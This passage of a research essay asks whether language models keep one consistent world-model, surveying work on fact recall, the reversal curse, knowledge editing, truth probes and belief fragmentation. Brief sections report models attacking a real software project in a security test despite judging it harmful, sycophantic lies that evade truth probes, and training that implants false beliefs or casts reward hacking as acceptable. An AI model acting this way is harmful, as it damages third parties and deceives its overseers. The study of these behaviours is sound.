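Nearly all these experiments used networks with no more than 1.5 billion weights and a single kind of training data. That is a good reason not to apply their scores directly to a large language model, which has been trained on street directions, maps described in words, and physics textbooks, and may also have learned to check its own output. But the random-walk network was trained on 4.7 billion tokens about the streets of one borough and still had gaps in its map, so a language model trained on far less data about a place may well have more gaps.

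The seating puzzles did involve large language models, but GPT-4 and the others are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their physics test on three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

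This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Even a model that had learned Newton's law would have had to infer that the law applied and then write out hundreds of very small numbers. The test measured whether the models applied the law unprompted, so it cannot show whether they lacked a consistent model of gravity.

Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5's score for following instructions dropped by 18.3 percent after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They take this as a sign of fracture. As evidence against fracture, they cite orderly geometric structures that other researchers have found in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. A model could have well-organised representations of some subjects but access them unreliably.

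To run the street test on a current model, researchers need to know every state of the world the test covers and which moves are possible in each. They can list these for a street map or a row of three seats, but not for most subjects that people discuss with a language model.

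## Is each fact stored once or in separate copies?

Researchers can study how a model stores and recalls a single fact even when the subject is too open-ended for the street test. If a model stored each fact once, it could use the same record to state the fact, check it and reason from it, and correcting that record would correct all three uses. If it stored separate copies, changing one could leave the others unchanged.

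### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. At the position of "Jordan", attention brings in information from "Michael", so the vector there comes to represent the full name. Feed-forward layers then add what the model has learned about the man. According to earlier research summarised in *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026), recall often depends on a few of these layers in the middle of the network, at the positions of the subject's name. Attention at the end of the prompt gathers this information and the fact that the question is about a sport, and the last layers turn the result into "basketball".

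A feed-forward layer can work like a memory of keys and values. If *h* is the vector it receives, it adds *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … to the residual stream. Each *v* is a fixed vector, the value, and each *m* measures how well *h* matches a particular pattern, the key. "Michael Jordan" matches certain keys, and their values carry information about basketball. This kind of lookup runs in one direction, because the vector for "basketball" matches other keys. The model may therefore be able to get from Jordan to basketball but not the reverse.

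In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, answers the Jordan question. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and then tested their findings by intervening on the original model.

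Lindsey and colleagues found a second mechanism, which controls whether the model answers at all. "Can't answer" features are active by default, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. Asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model apologised instead of naming a sport. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. The model can also make this kind of error without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. So the model's recognition that it can answer is separate from the answer itself. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from the successes.

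### Stating a fact and checking it

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar separation in how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the colour of bananas. They asked the model to answer yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered no. They had expected it to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare that with the colour in the statement, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

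Instead, two sets of attention heads compare the words directly. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. Later layers turn the first signal into "yes" and the second into "no". When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer flipped to "no". Scaling up the output of a single head was enough to flip it.

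The same heads check sums. To judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model uses features for numbers that are five apart and checks whether the second number in the sum is a five. It doesn't seem to calculate 23 first. People also check some answers without calculating them, as when someone rejects 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because it is far too big.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compared a model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page five and pasta the best on page 17. He said it would make no sense to ask which the book really believes, because "It's a book!" The Decoder also reports that Claude's mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming the statement "aren't connected to each other".

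That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Kamath and colleagues showed that the model can check the colour without first producing it, but not that the two processes share nothing. Both presumably begin with the same representation of a banana. The heads that do the checking also work for fruit and for arithmetic, so they are hardly a separate store of banana facts. Still, the association between bananas and yellow seems to exist in at least two forms, one that can produce the word "yellow" and one that can check it. Nothing in the model's design forces them to agree, but they usually do, presumably because the model learned both from the same texts.

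### From A to B, but not from B to A

The best-known evidence for separate copies concerns the order in which a model learns a name and a description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", using 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7 percent of questions that also began with the description. When the name came first, it never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset.

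"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. It identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal personal information. But Llama-1 models, which had no such privacy training, showed the same asymmetry.

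By early 2026 the gap was much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the preceding passage in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the article and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the difference from nine percentage points to two.

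The reversed order was no harder in multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one of them. But the results also fit a model that stores the association in only one direction, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer. Suppose a model has learned only that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If asked which of four bands played its first gig there, the model can recall each band's first venue and pick the band that matches. Reasoning before answering may help for the same reason, since the model can write down candidates and check them in the direction it learned.

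Calderon and colleagues found that the wording of a question made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 comparisons. This is evidence against models storing a separate copy of each fact for each phrasing, although a model's answer about a particular fact could still change with the wording.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines whether a model that answers in both directions has joined the two, by looking inside models trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse. One method shows the model a fact with a blank in place of the first name, followed by the complete fact, so that it learns to fill the blank from what comes after. After this training, a 4-billion-weight Gemma model answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. It answered none when the researchers never blanked out the first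 name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's activations as it was about to answer "A is …" and "… is B", and found them far apart. A probe also couldn't tell whether a shift in activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact, so they found no sign of a general operation for reversing facts. They think the model had learned a second entry for each fact.

One weakness of this comparison is that the model is preparing to output B in one case and A in the other, so its activations should differ even if both answers come from one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that the two directions should still be more closely connected than unrelated facts are. But they looked only for linear connections, and they acknowledge that a more complicated one could exist. The result makes separate records likely in small models, and it shows that correct answers in both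 directions are poor evidence of a single record.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Another approach is to edit one fact in a model and see what else changes. Knowledge editing usually begins by locating the layers that matter most for recalling the fact. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in those layers so that the model gives a new answer about the same subject. For example, researchers might change the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

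In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a leading method of this kind, AlphaEdit, on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false fact without the others. An edited model might repeat the new temperature but plan a bakery's safety rules around the old one. The test was demanding because the false facts were stories several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single sentences before AlphaEdit could use them.

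Edits can also fail for the very sentence that the researchers changed. Baser and colleagues found that the model gave its old answer 38.6 percent of the time when the same text was split into tokens in an unusual way. The old association was therefore still somewhere in the weights. The model may still have had only one copy before the edit, since an edit may add a new response to one pattern of activations without erasing the old one.

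Making edits harder to bypass also changed facts related to the edited one. Ordinary further training suppressed the old answers more thoroughly than editing did, but its side effects on other knowledge were more than five times as large. If each fact were stored in its own separate copies, rewriting one copy would leave other facts alone. A model seems instead to have several routes to the same fact and to use some of the same weights for different facts, so an edit can miss some consequences of a fact and still damage unrelated facts.

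### One set of features for three languages

If models kept separate copies of what they know, they would probably keep one for each language. Anthropic describes this possibility as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

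Interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the features for "antonym" in each version with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in that version's language. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They had to amplify the synonym features to six times their normal strength, so the model may also represent the operation in other ways.

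"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how much languages share features by recording which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then dividing the number active in both by the number active in at least one. If 60 features were active in an English paragraph, 60 in its French translation and 40 in both, the overlap would be 40/80, or 0.5. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers mostly used features specific to one language. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had a privileged role, because the shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to words in other languages.

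These results are about the meanings of words and passages, so they don't prove that a model that learns a date from a French text can recall it in Chinese. But they make it more likely, because if "Michael Jordan" produces similar vectors in the middle layers in both languages, those vectors can match the same keys there.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also shares features across subjects. When it adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. It apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

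GPT-3 could add pencils but had trouble adding chickens, which suggested that its representations were fractured. This feature is a counterexample in a newer model. However, when a user asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, though it had used a different method. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

### Training on a world in which the fact is true

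Direct edits spread poorly to related facts, but further training on text can do much better. In the same study, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, as if a false claim were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 on these documents together with ordinary web pages. The model that learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The new temperature also affected its answers about safety in commercial kitchens and its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depend on how quickly ovens wear out. The trained models mostly kept their false beliefs when another model argued with them.

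This is the best evidence that a change in stored knowledge can carry over to related reasoning. But the documents were based on detailed descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, and those descriptions included some of its implications. The model may therefore have learned some consequences directly from the documents. Training on varied documents also worked better than training on paraphrases of the description, which is consistent with a fact carrying over partly because it appears in many settings during training.

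The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, and the training also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify it as false. The weights still contained the old physics, and the task determined which version the model used.

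Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a smaller Llama model, they also ran a stricter test, searching for any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. This test picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. The probe might be detecting something about the style of the synthetic documents, so picking out a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

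Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training on synthetic documents could predictably steer a model's later learning when the documents added a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but when further training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned. This should not have happened if the models had fully absorbed the idea that reward hacking was harmless. The documents had changed what the models said about reward hacking, but an older association between reward hacking and bad behaviour still affected how they learned.

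### Stored separately, used together

All of this counts against a persistent world-model that stores each fact once and updates everything that depends on a fact when it is corrected. However, Metzinger's constraint applies to active content, and a model can combine facts that it stores separately.

Lindsey and colleagues' clearest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To complete it, Claude 3.5 Haiku needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model may store the two facts in quite different weights, but recalling the first puts a representation of Texas into the residual stream, where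 the weights that store the second can read it.

The reversal curse also largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" from a prompt that contains "A is B". The curse limits how the model retrieves facts from its weights, not how it uses facts already in front of it. People have milder versions of the same problem. Most can recite the alphabet much more easily forwards than backwards, but they can work out which letter comes before *q* by starting a little earlier and reciting forwards.

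A fact can affect related reasoning without being stored in the weights. Slocum and colleagues found that a model whose prompt asserted a false fact also used it in related tasks and estimates, though it often abandoned the fact under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document stating its fact at the top. They then put new false facts in the prompt. On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the model reasoned from most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained on that fact did, and it didn't mention the prompt as its source. However, it was easier to persuade to abandon the fact than the models trained on it. Its activations showed little sign that it represented the fact as false, whereas the original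 model's activations did.

Separate storage can still cause problems within a single text. A model processing a text about Mary Lee Pfeiffer may not retrieve anything about Tom Cruise, which leaves its picture of the situation incomplete but not contradictory. A contradiction becomes possible when two routes to an answer are active together, as in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the route through Texas. When they replaced Texas with California, the shortcut still led to Austin, but the other route led to Sacramento, which was the answer the model gave.

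## Why do a model's answers contradict each other across prompts?

When a model has two routes to an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had from Dallas to Austin, the prompt may determine which one produces the output. Asking for the same information in two ways can then produce two different answers. A model with a single consistent world-model could also contradict itself in this way, although people often cite such contradictions as evidence that language models have a patchwork of world-models.

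Suppose a model tells one user that a human hand has 27 bones and another that it has 19. The model may have sampled the second number by chance. It may have taken "hand" to exclude the wrist, which has eight bones. The second user may have said she thought the answer was 19, or asked the model to play a medieval surgeon. The contradiction is evidence that the model represents the hand in two different ways only to the extent that researchers can rule out these explanations.

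### Why mistakes are better evidence than correct answers

Correct answers to two questions about the same thing are consistent, however the model produced them. A model could answer that one hand has 27 bones and two hands have 54 by recalling the two numbers through unrelated processes, or by working out both from one representation of a hand.

A model's mistakes can show whether its answers come from one representation or from unrelated processes. Each finger has three of the small bones called phalanges, but the thumb has only two. If a model had one representation of the hand that wrongly gave the thumb three, it would count 28 bones in one hand and 56 in two. It would list 15 phalanges instead of 14, and it might describe a joint that thumbs don't have. Unrelated processes could each make a mistake about hands, but there is little reason to expect their mistakes to fit together.

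Matching mistakes are much stronger evidence of a single representation than correct answers are. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 90 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of nine equally likely wrong answers, and each wrong answer to the first question fits exactly one wrong answer to the second. If one representation produces both answers, the model will get both right 90 percent of the time and make matching mistakes the other 10 percent. If two unrelated processes produce them, it will get both right 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and make matching mistakes about 0.11 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9). A pair of correct answers therefore favours the single representation by only 1.1 to one, while a pair of matching mistakes favours it by 90 to one.

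Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o makes the same mistakes across different prompts. It did so regardless of how they phrased a prompt or which language they wrote it in. But its answers were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect "a single universal world model".

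The first result is evidence against a separate store of facts for each phrasing or language, and it is consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of shared features across languages. The second is harder to interpret, because a very different prompt may require extra steps. To say what share of the body's 206 bones are in the hands, a model has to double the number of bones in one hand and divide by 206. If it makes a mistake in the division, its answer will be inconsistent with its other answers even if it has only one representation of the hand. Researchers could check for this by giving the model the number of bones in a hand and seeing whether it calculates the share correctly.

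Matching mistakes can also wrongly suggest that two answers come from the same process. If many websites give the same wrong number, two unrelated processes may both learn it. The most informative mistakes are odd ones that nobody is likely to have written down.

### One try and sixteen tries

The best evidence on current models' consistency comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that use different names, a different order of clauses or a different picture. They asked each question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in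 a family correctly four times each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had a 97.8 percent chance of being right on every try, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. On average, it had a 97.9 percent chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5 percent chance of answering it correctly all four times. For GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, the same figures were 85.4 and 60.9 percent, so it often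 got the same question right on some tries and wrong on others. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

A model clearly contradicts itself only when it gives different answers to the identical question. A low family score doesn't measure how often this happens, because the variants often have different correct answers. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture and counts them correctly in another is unreliable but hasn't contradicted itself.

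The scores show that the models rarely lack a skill altogether. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family had been unrelated, it would have passed 77.4 percent of families, only slightly fewer than it did. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on just one question, often the same one for different models. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 tries, and the other three questions had 11 failures in total. When models from three companies all fail the same question, the most likely reason is that something about the question is difficult, although shared training data could also give them the same weakness.

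Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models presumably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions.

### Chance and misreading

Some contradictions arise by chance, because the program that selects each token usually picks at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If "27" has a probability of 90 percent and "19" has 10 percent, about one user in ten will read that a hand has 19 bones, although the model is in the same state each time. To test whether chance explains a contradiction, researchers can repeat each prompt many times or read the probabilities directly. The contradiction was due to chance if both prompts give 27 nine times out of ten, but it needs another explanation if one prompt nearly always gives 27 and the other nearly always gives 19.

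A model can also contradict itself because it slips in carrying out a procedure. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures of this kind on text questions, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different one. It would be odd to attribute that final answer to a second world-model.

Misreading was much more common. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, according to another language model that Kelly and colleagues used to classify them. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on pictures. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, a model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the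 one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

Researchers can test for misreading by presenting the same information in a form that is hard to misread. They can describe the mugs in words, or ask for the number of bones in a hand "including the wrist". If the contradiction disappears, the model had been answering different questions about the mugs or hands rather than giving contradictory answers to the same one.

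### Deference and role-play

People sometimes answer a question without estimating what is true. Someone who is asked whether a plan can succeed may offer encouragement instead of odds, as the forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* points out. Language models can do something similar, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement.

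Keeping the question fixed and varying only the user's stated opinion isn't quite enough to test for deference, because an opinion can also be evidence. A model with a single, well-integrated world-model might reasonably become less sure of 27 if a hand surgeon insisted on 19. A better test would attribute the same opinion, with the same credentials, to the user in one conversation and to a stranger in another. The evidence is equally good in both, so a model that gives way only to the user is deferring.

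Giving a model a character can change a much wider range of answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* gave eight models two questionnaires designed for people. The first is about how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is, and the second covers 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and the source of morality. Each model answered both questionnaires with no special instructions, and again after a single sentence that gave it an identity.

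On the first questionnaire, "You are a philosopher." had no effect, and telling the models that they were tax accountants, honest or dishonest, had only a small effect. These prompts had more effect on the second questionnaire. The philosopher's answers moved towards a spiritual view of reality and the accountant's towards hierarchical authority. Of these personas, the accountant who helped clients evade taxes changed the most positions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care changed more than half of the positions. Holding a 60-message conversation with a copy of itself also changed a model's answers to both questionnaires. Chance can't explain much of this, at least on the first questionnaire, where a model's answers varied little when the researchers repeated it with the same prompt.

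A model may also answer as a character when it hasn't been assigned an identity. The researchers compared an early version of Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text, with a version Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. The early version described the world about as favourably as people do, while the assistant version described it as less good, less safe and less alive.

However, these questions are mostly about outlook. A woman asked to speak as a tax accountant might also sound more in favour of hierarchy without having changed her mind. The researchers acknowledge that the positions a model states may not match the internal representations that guide its behaviour elsewhere.

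A more informative test would assign the model a character, ask a factual question, and then ask the model to drop the role in the same conversation. Suppose the model answers 19 bones as the barber-surgeon and 27 out of character. It has then kept track of both the character's belief and the fact, which is possible with a single world-model. If the model still answers 19 after dropping the role, but would have answered 27 had it never played one, the character's belief has replaced its own.

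*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* takes a less charitable view of role-play, comparing a language model to an improvising actor who switches characters to suit each new line, without warning and without a clear boundary between fantasy and fact. In a reply to a comment, its author says such a model has "a bunch of fragments". In one of the post's examples, GPT-3.5 answers a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books. The commenter objected that GPT-3.5 had explicitly placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, so it seemed to distinguish fiction from fact. He attributed invented facts largely to training that rewards a model more for attempting an answer than for admitting ignorance.

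The commenter is right about the example. Labelling a story as a story is a way of fitting it into a single world-model, and people do it all the time. But the improvisation theory predicts that the model will sometimes stop treating the story as a story later in the conversation, and one good answer can't refute that.

### Two pictures of the same thing

If a contradiction remains after all of these tests, different internal models become a more plausible cause. Researchers could test for them more directly by asking, in each of the two contexts that produced the contradiction, other questions whose answers depend on the number of bones. If the answers in one context all fit a thumb with two phalanges, and those in the other all fit a thumb with three, the model has a different coherent picture of the hand in each context. If the three-phalange answer fits none of the others, it is an isolated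 error rather than part of a second picture.

An intervention could then show whether the two pictures are connected. Researchers would find an edit to the activations that corrects what the model says about the thumb in the second context, then apply the reverse edit in the first. If the model uses the same representation in both, the reverse edit should make it say in the first context that the thumb has an extra phalanx. Wolfram and Schein's result makes it reasonable to look for such cases, but they studied only GPT-4o's answers.

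Kelly and colleagues' results give less reason to expect that a model has two different pictures of the world. The failures are mostly visual, and a model that fails one question usually passes its variants, so scattered errors explain the pattern at least as well.

### Does the representation of truth carry over?

A model that defers to users might agree that a hand has 19 bones while its activations still represent the statement as false. A probe that detected truth in every context would reveal this. Such a probe would also be evidence that the model represents truth in one format, which a world-model shared across tasks requires. Work on truth probes usually starts from Marks and Tegmark's.

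Such a probe might be responding only to the words in a statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a check on Marks and Tegmark's data using a simple program that was given the words of each statement but not the model's activations. On most datasets, the program predicted truth about as well as guessing. When trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, it scored 0.35, which is worse than guessing. So where truth probes carry over from one dataset to another, the wording probably isn't the reason.

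*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on Llama 3.3's activations for any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sycophantic lies were less separate from other falsehoods in the activations of models without assistant training. Assistant training therefore seems to increase this separation, which makes sycophantic lies harder to detect with an ordinary truth probe.

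A probe trained on all the types of data at once, including sycophancy, did well on each of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as evidence that some directions in the activations represent truth in general. But a probe could also get this result by combining two separate markers. Suppose the model marks the truth of ordinary statements along a direction *u* and the honesty of its replies to users along a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length one. An ordinary statement then adds *tu* to the activations and a reply adds *tv*, where *t* is 1 for true and −1 for false. A probe along *u* + *v* outputs *t* in both cases, because (*u* + *v*) · *tu* = *t* and (*u* + *v*) · *tv* = *t*, even though the model has no general marker of truth. To rule this out, researchers would have to intervene along *u* alone and see whether that changed how often the model flattered users.

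An instruction can change what a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on statements alone with probes trained on the same statements plus a request to judge whether they were correct. In the early and middle layers, the two sets of probes mostly pointed in very different directions, which were almost perpendicular for factual recall tasks. Probes trained without the instruction often did much worse when it was present, though less so for arithmetic. Part of the difference may arise because the instruction leads the model to prepare a reply of "correct" or "incorrect", which it doesn't do when it is only reading a statement.

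Role-play can change which answers a model represents as factual. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines a model's activations as it processes prewritten conversations. In one, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The activations still separated true from false answers to general questions, but for questions about the conversation's subject the separation reversed, so the model represented factual answers as non-factual and non-factual answers as factual.

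An actor who privately keeps to the facts would not show this reversal. Instead, the model seems to build a picture of what is true in each conversation and use its usual knowledge for everything the conversation doesn't touch. The probe may also be detecting what the current speaker would assert, which normally matches the truth. That would fit Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, in which the network represented the type of author it was imitating. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) develops the related idea that if a model's truthfulness depends on which character it is playing, probes aimed at the character may generalize better than probes trained directly on true and false statements.

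The different characters a model plays seem to share some internal structure. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict the preferences of seven characters played by one model. A probe trained on one character predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. For every pair, the probe predicted better than would be expected from the similarity between the two characters' preferences, yet the probes' directions were only weakly aligned. The result makes it less likely that a model has a wholly separate mechanism for each character, although it concerns preferences rather than beliefs about the world.

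### Judging and acting

Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report, describes simulated replays of that test. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked simply whether the project's maintainer was real.

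The judgement may never have reached the process that chose the action, which would be a failure of global availability. Or it may have reached that process and been outweighed, as when a person knows that something is harmful and does it anyway. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by looking for the judgement in the model's activations just before the attack, then strengthening it to see whether the model stops.

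## Do contradictory beliefs rule out a single conscious world-model in humans?

People also contradict themselves from one occasion to the next, but few would conclude from this that they lack a single conscious world. Some philosophers explain such contradictions by saying that human belief is fragmented. On this theory, a person has several bodies of belief, each more or less consistent, and relies on different ones in different situations.

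### A street and a railway in Princeton

The best-known example of contradictory beliefs is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north–south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees.

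Lewis held each of the three beliefs but denies that he ever believed all three together. His beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and different fragments were active in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he decided that he had been wrong about both directions and that the street and railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

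Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis might have behaved before that. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel. Egan argues that a single inconsistent map would not explain this behaviour, partly because it is hard to say how someone who believed in an impossible layout would act. Lewis acts in each place as if Princeton had a different but perfectly possible layout, rather than choosing directions at random or taking up exotic geometry. Egan therefore adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas from which people select the map they need.

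### Information for one purpose but not another

Fragments can also differ without contradicting each other when one contains information that another lacks. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. His memory works in only one direction, like a language model's under the reversal curse. Elga and Rayo compare it to a phone book sorted by name, which is little help to someone who has a number and wants the name. Similarly, most English speakers know how to spell "dreamt" but have to think hard when asked for a word that ends in "mt".

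Elga and Rayo also imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she believes both descriptions would not distinguish her from a witness who picked out beardless men and described bearded ones. Elga and Rayo propose describing a person's mind with a table that pairs each purpose with the information the person can use for it.

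Such a table could fit any behaviour if it divided purposes finely enough, and then it would explain nothing. Egan acknowledges this danger, as do Elga and Rayo. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that describing beliefs as fragmented makes theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a rival approach, on which people have undivided beliefs but a limited ability to process what they represent.

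This dispute matters less here than it might seem. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) treat fragmentation as a claim about how the mind stores information. But they see no important difference between a mind with two stores that can search only one at a time and a mind with one store that can search only half of it. In either case, a person can have conflicting beliefs that don't come to mind together.

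### Impossible maps of familiar places

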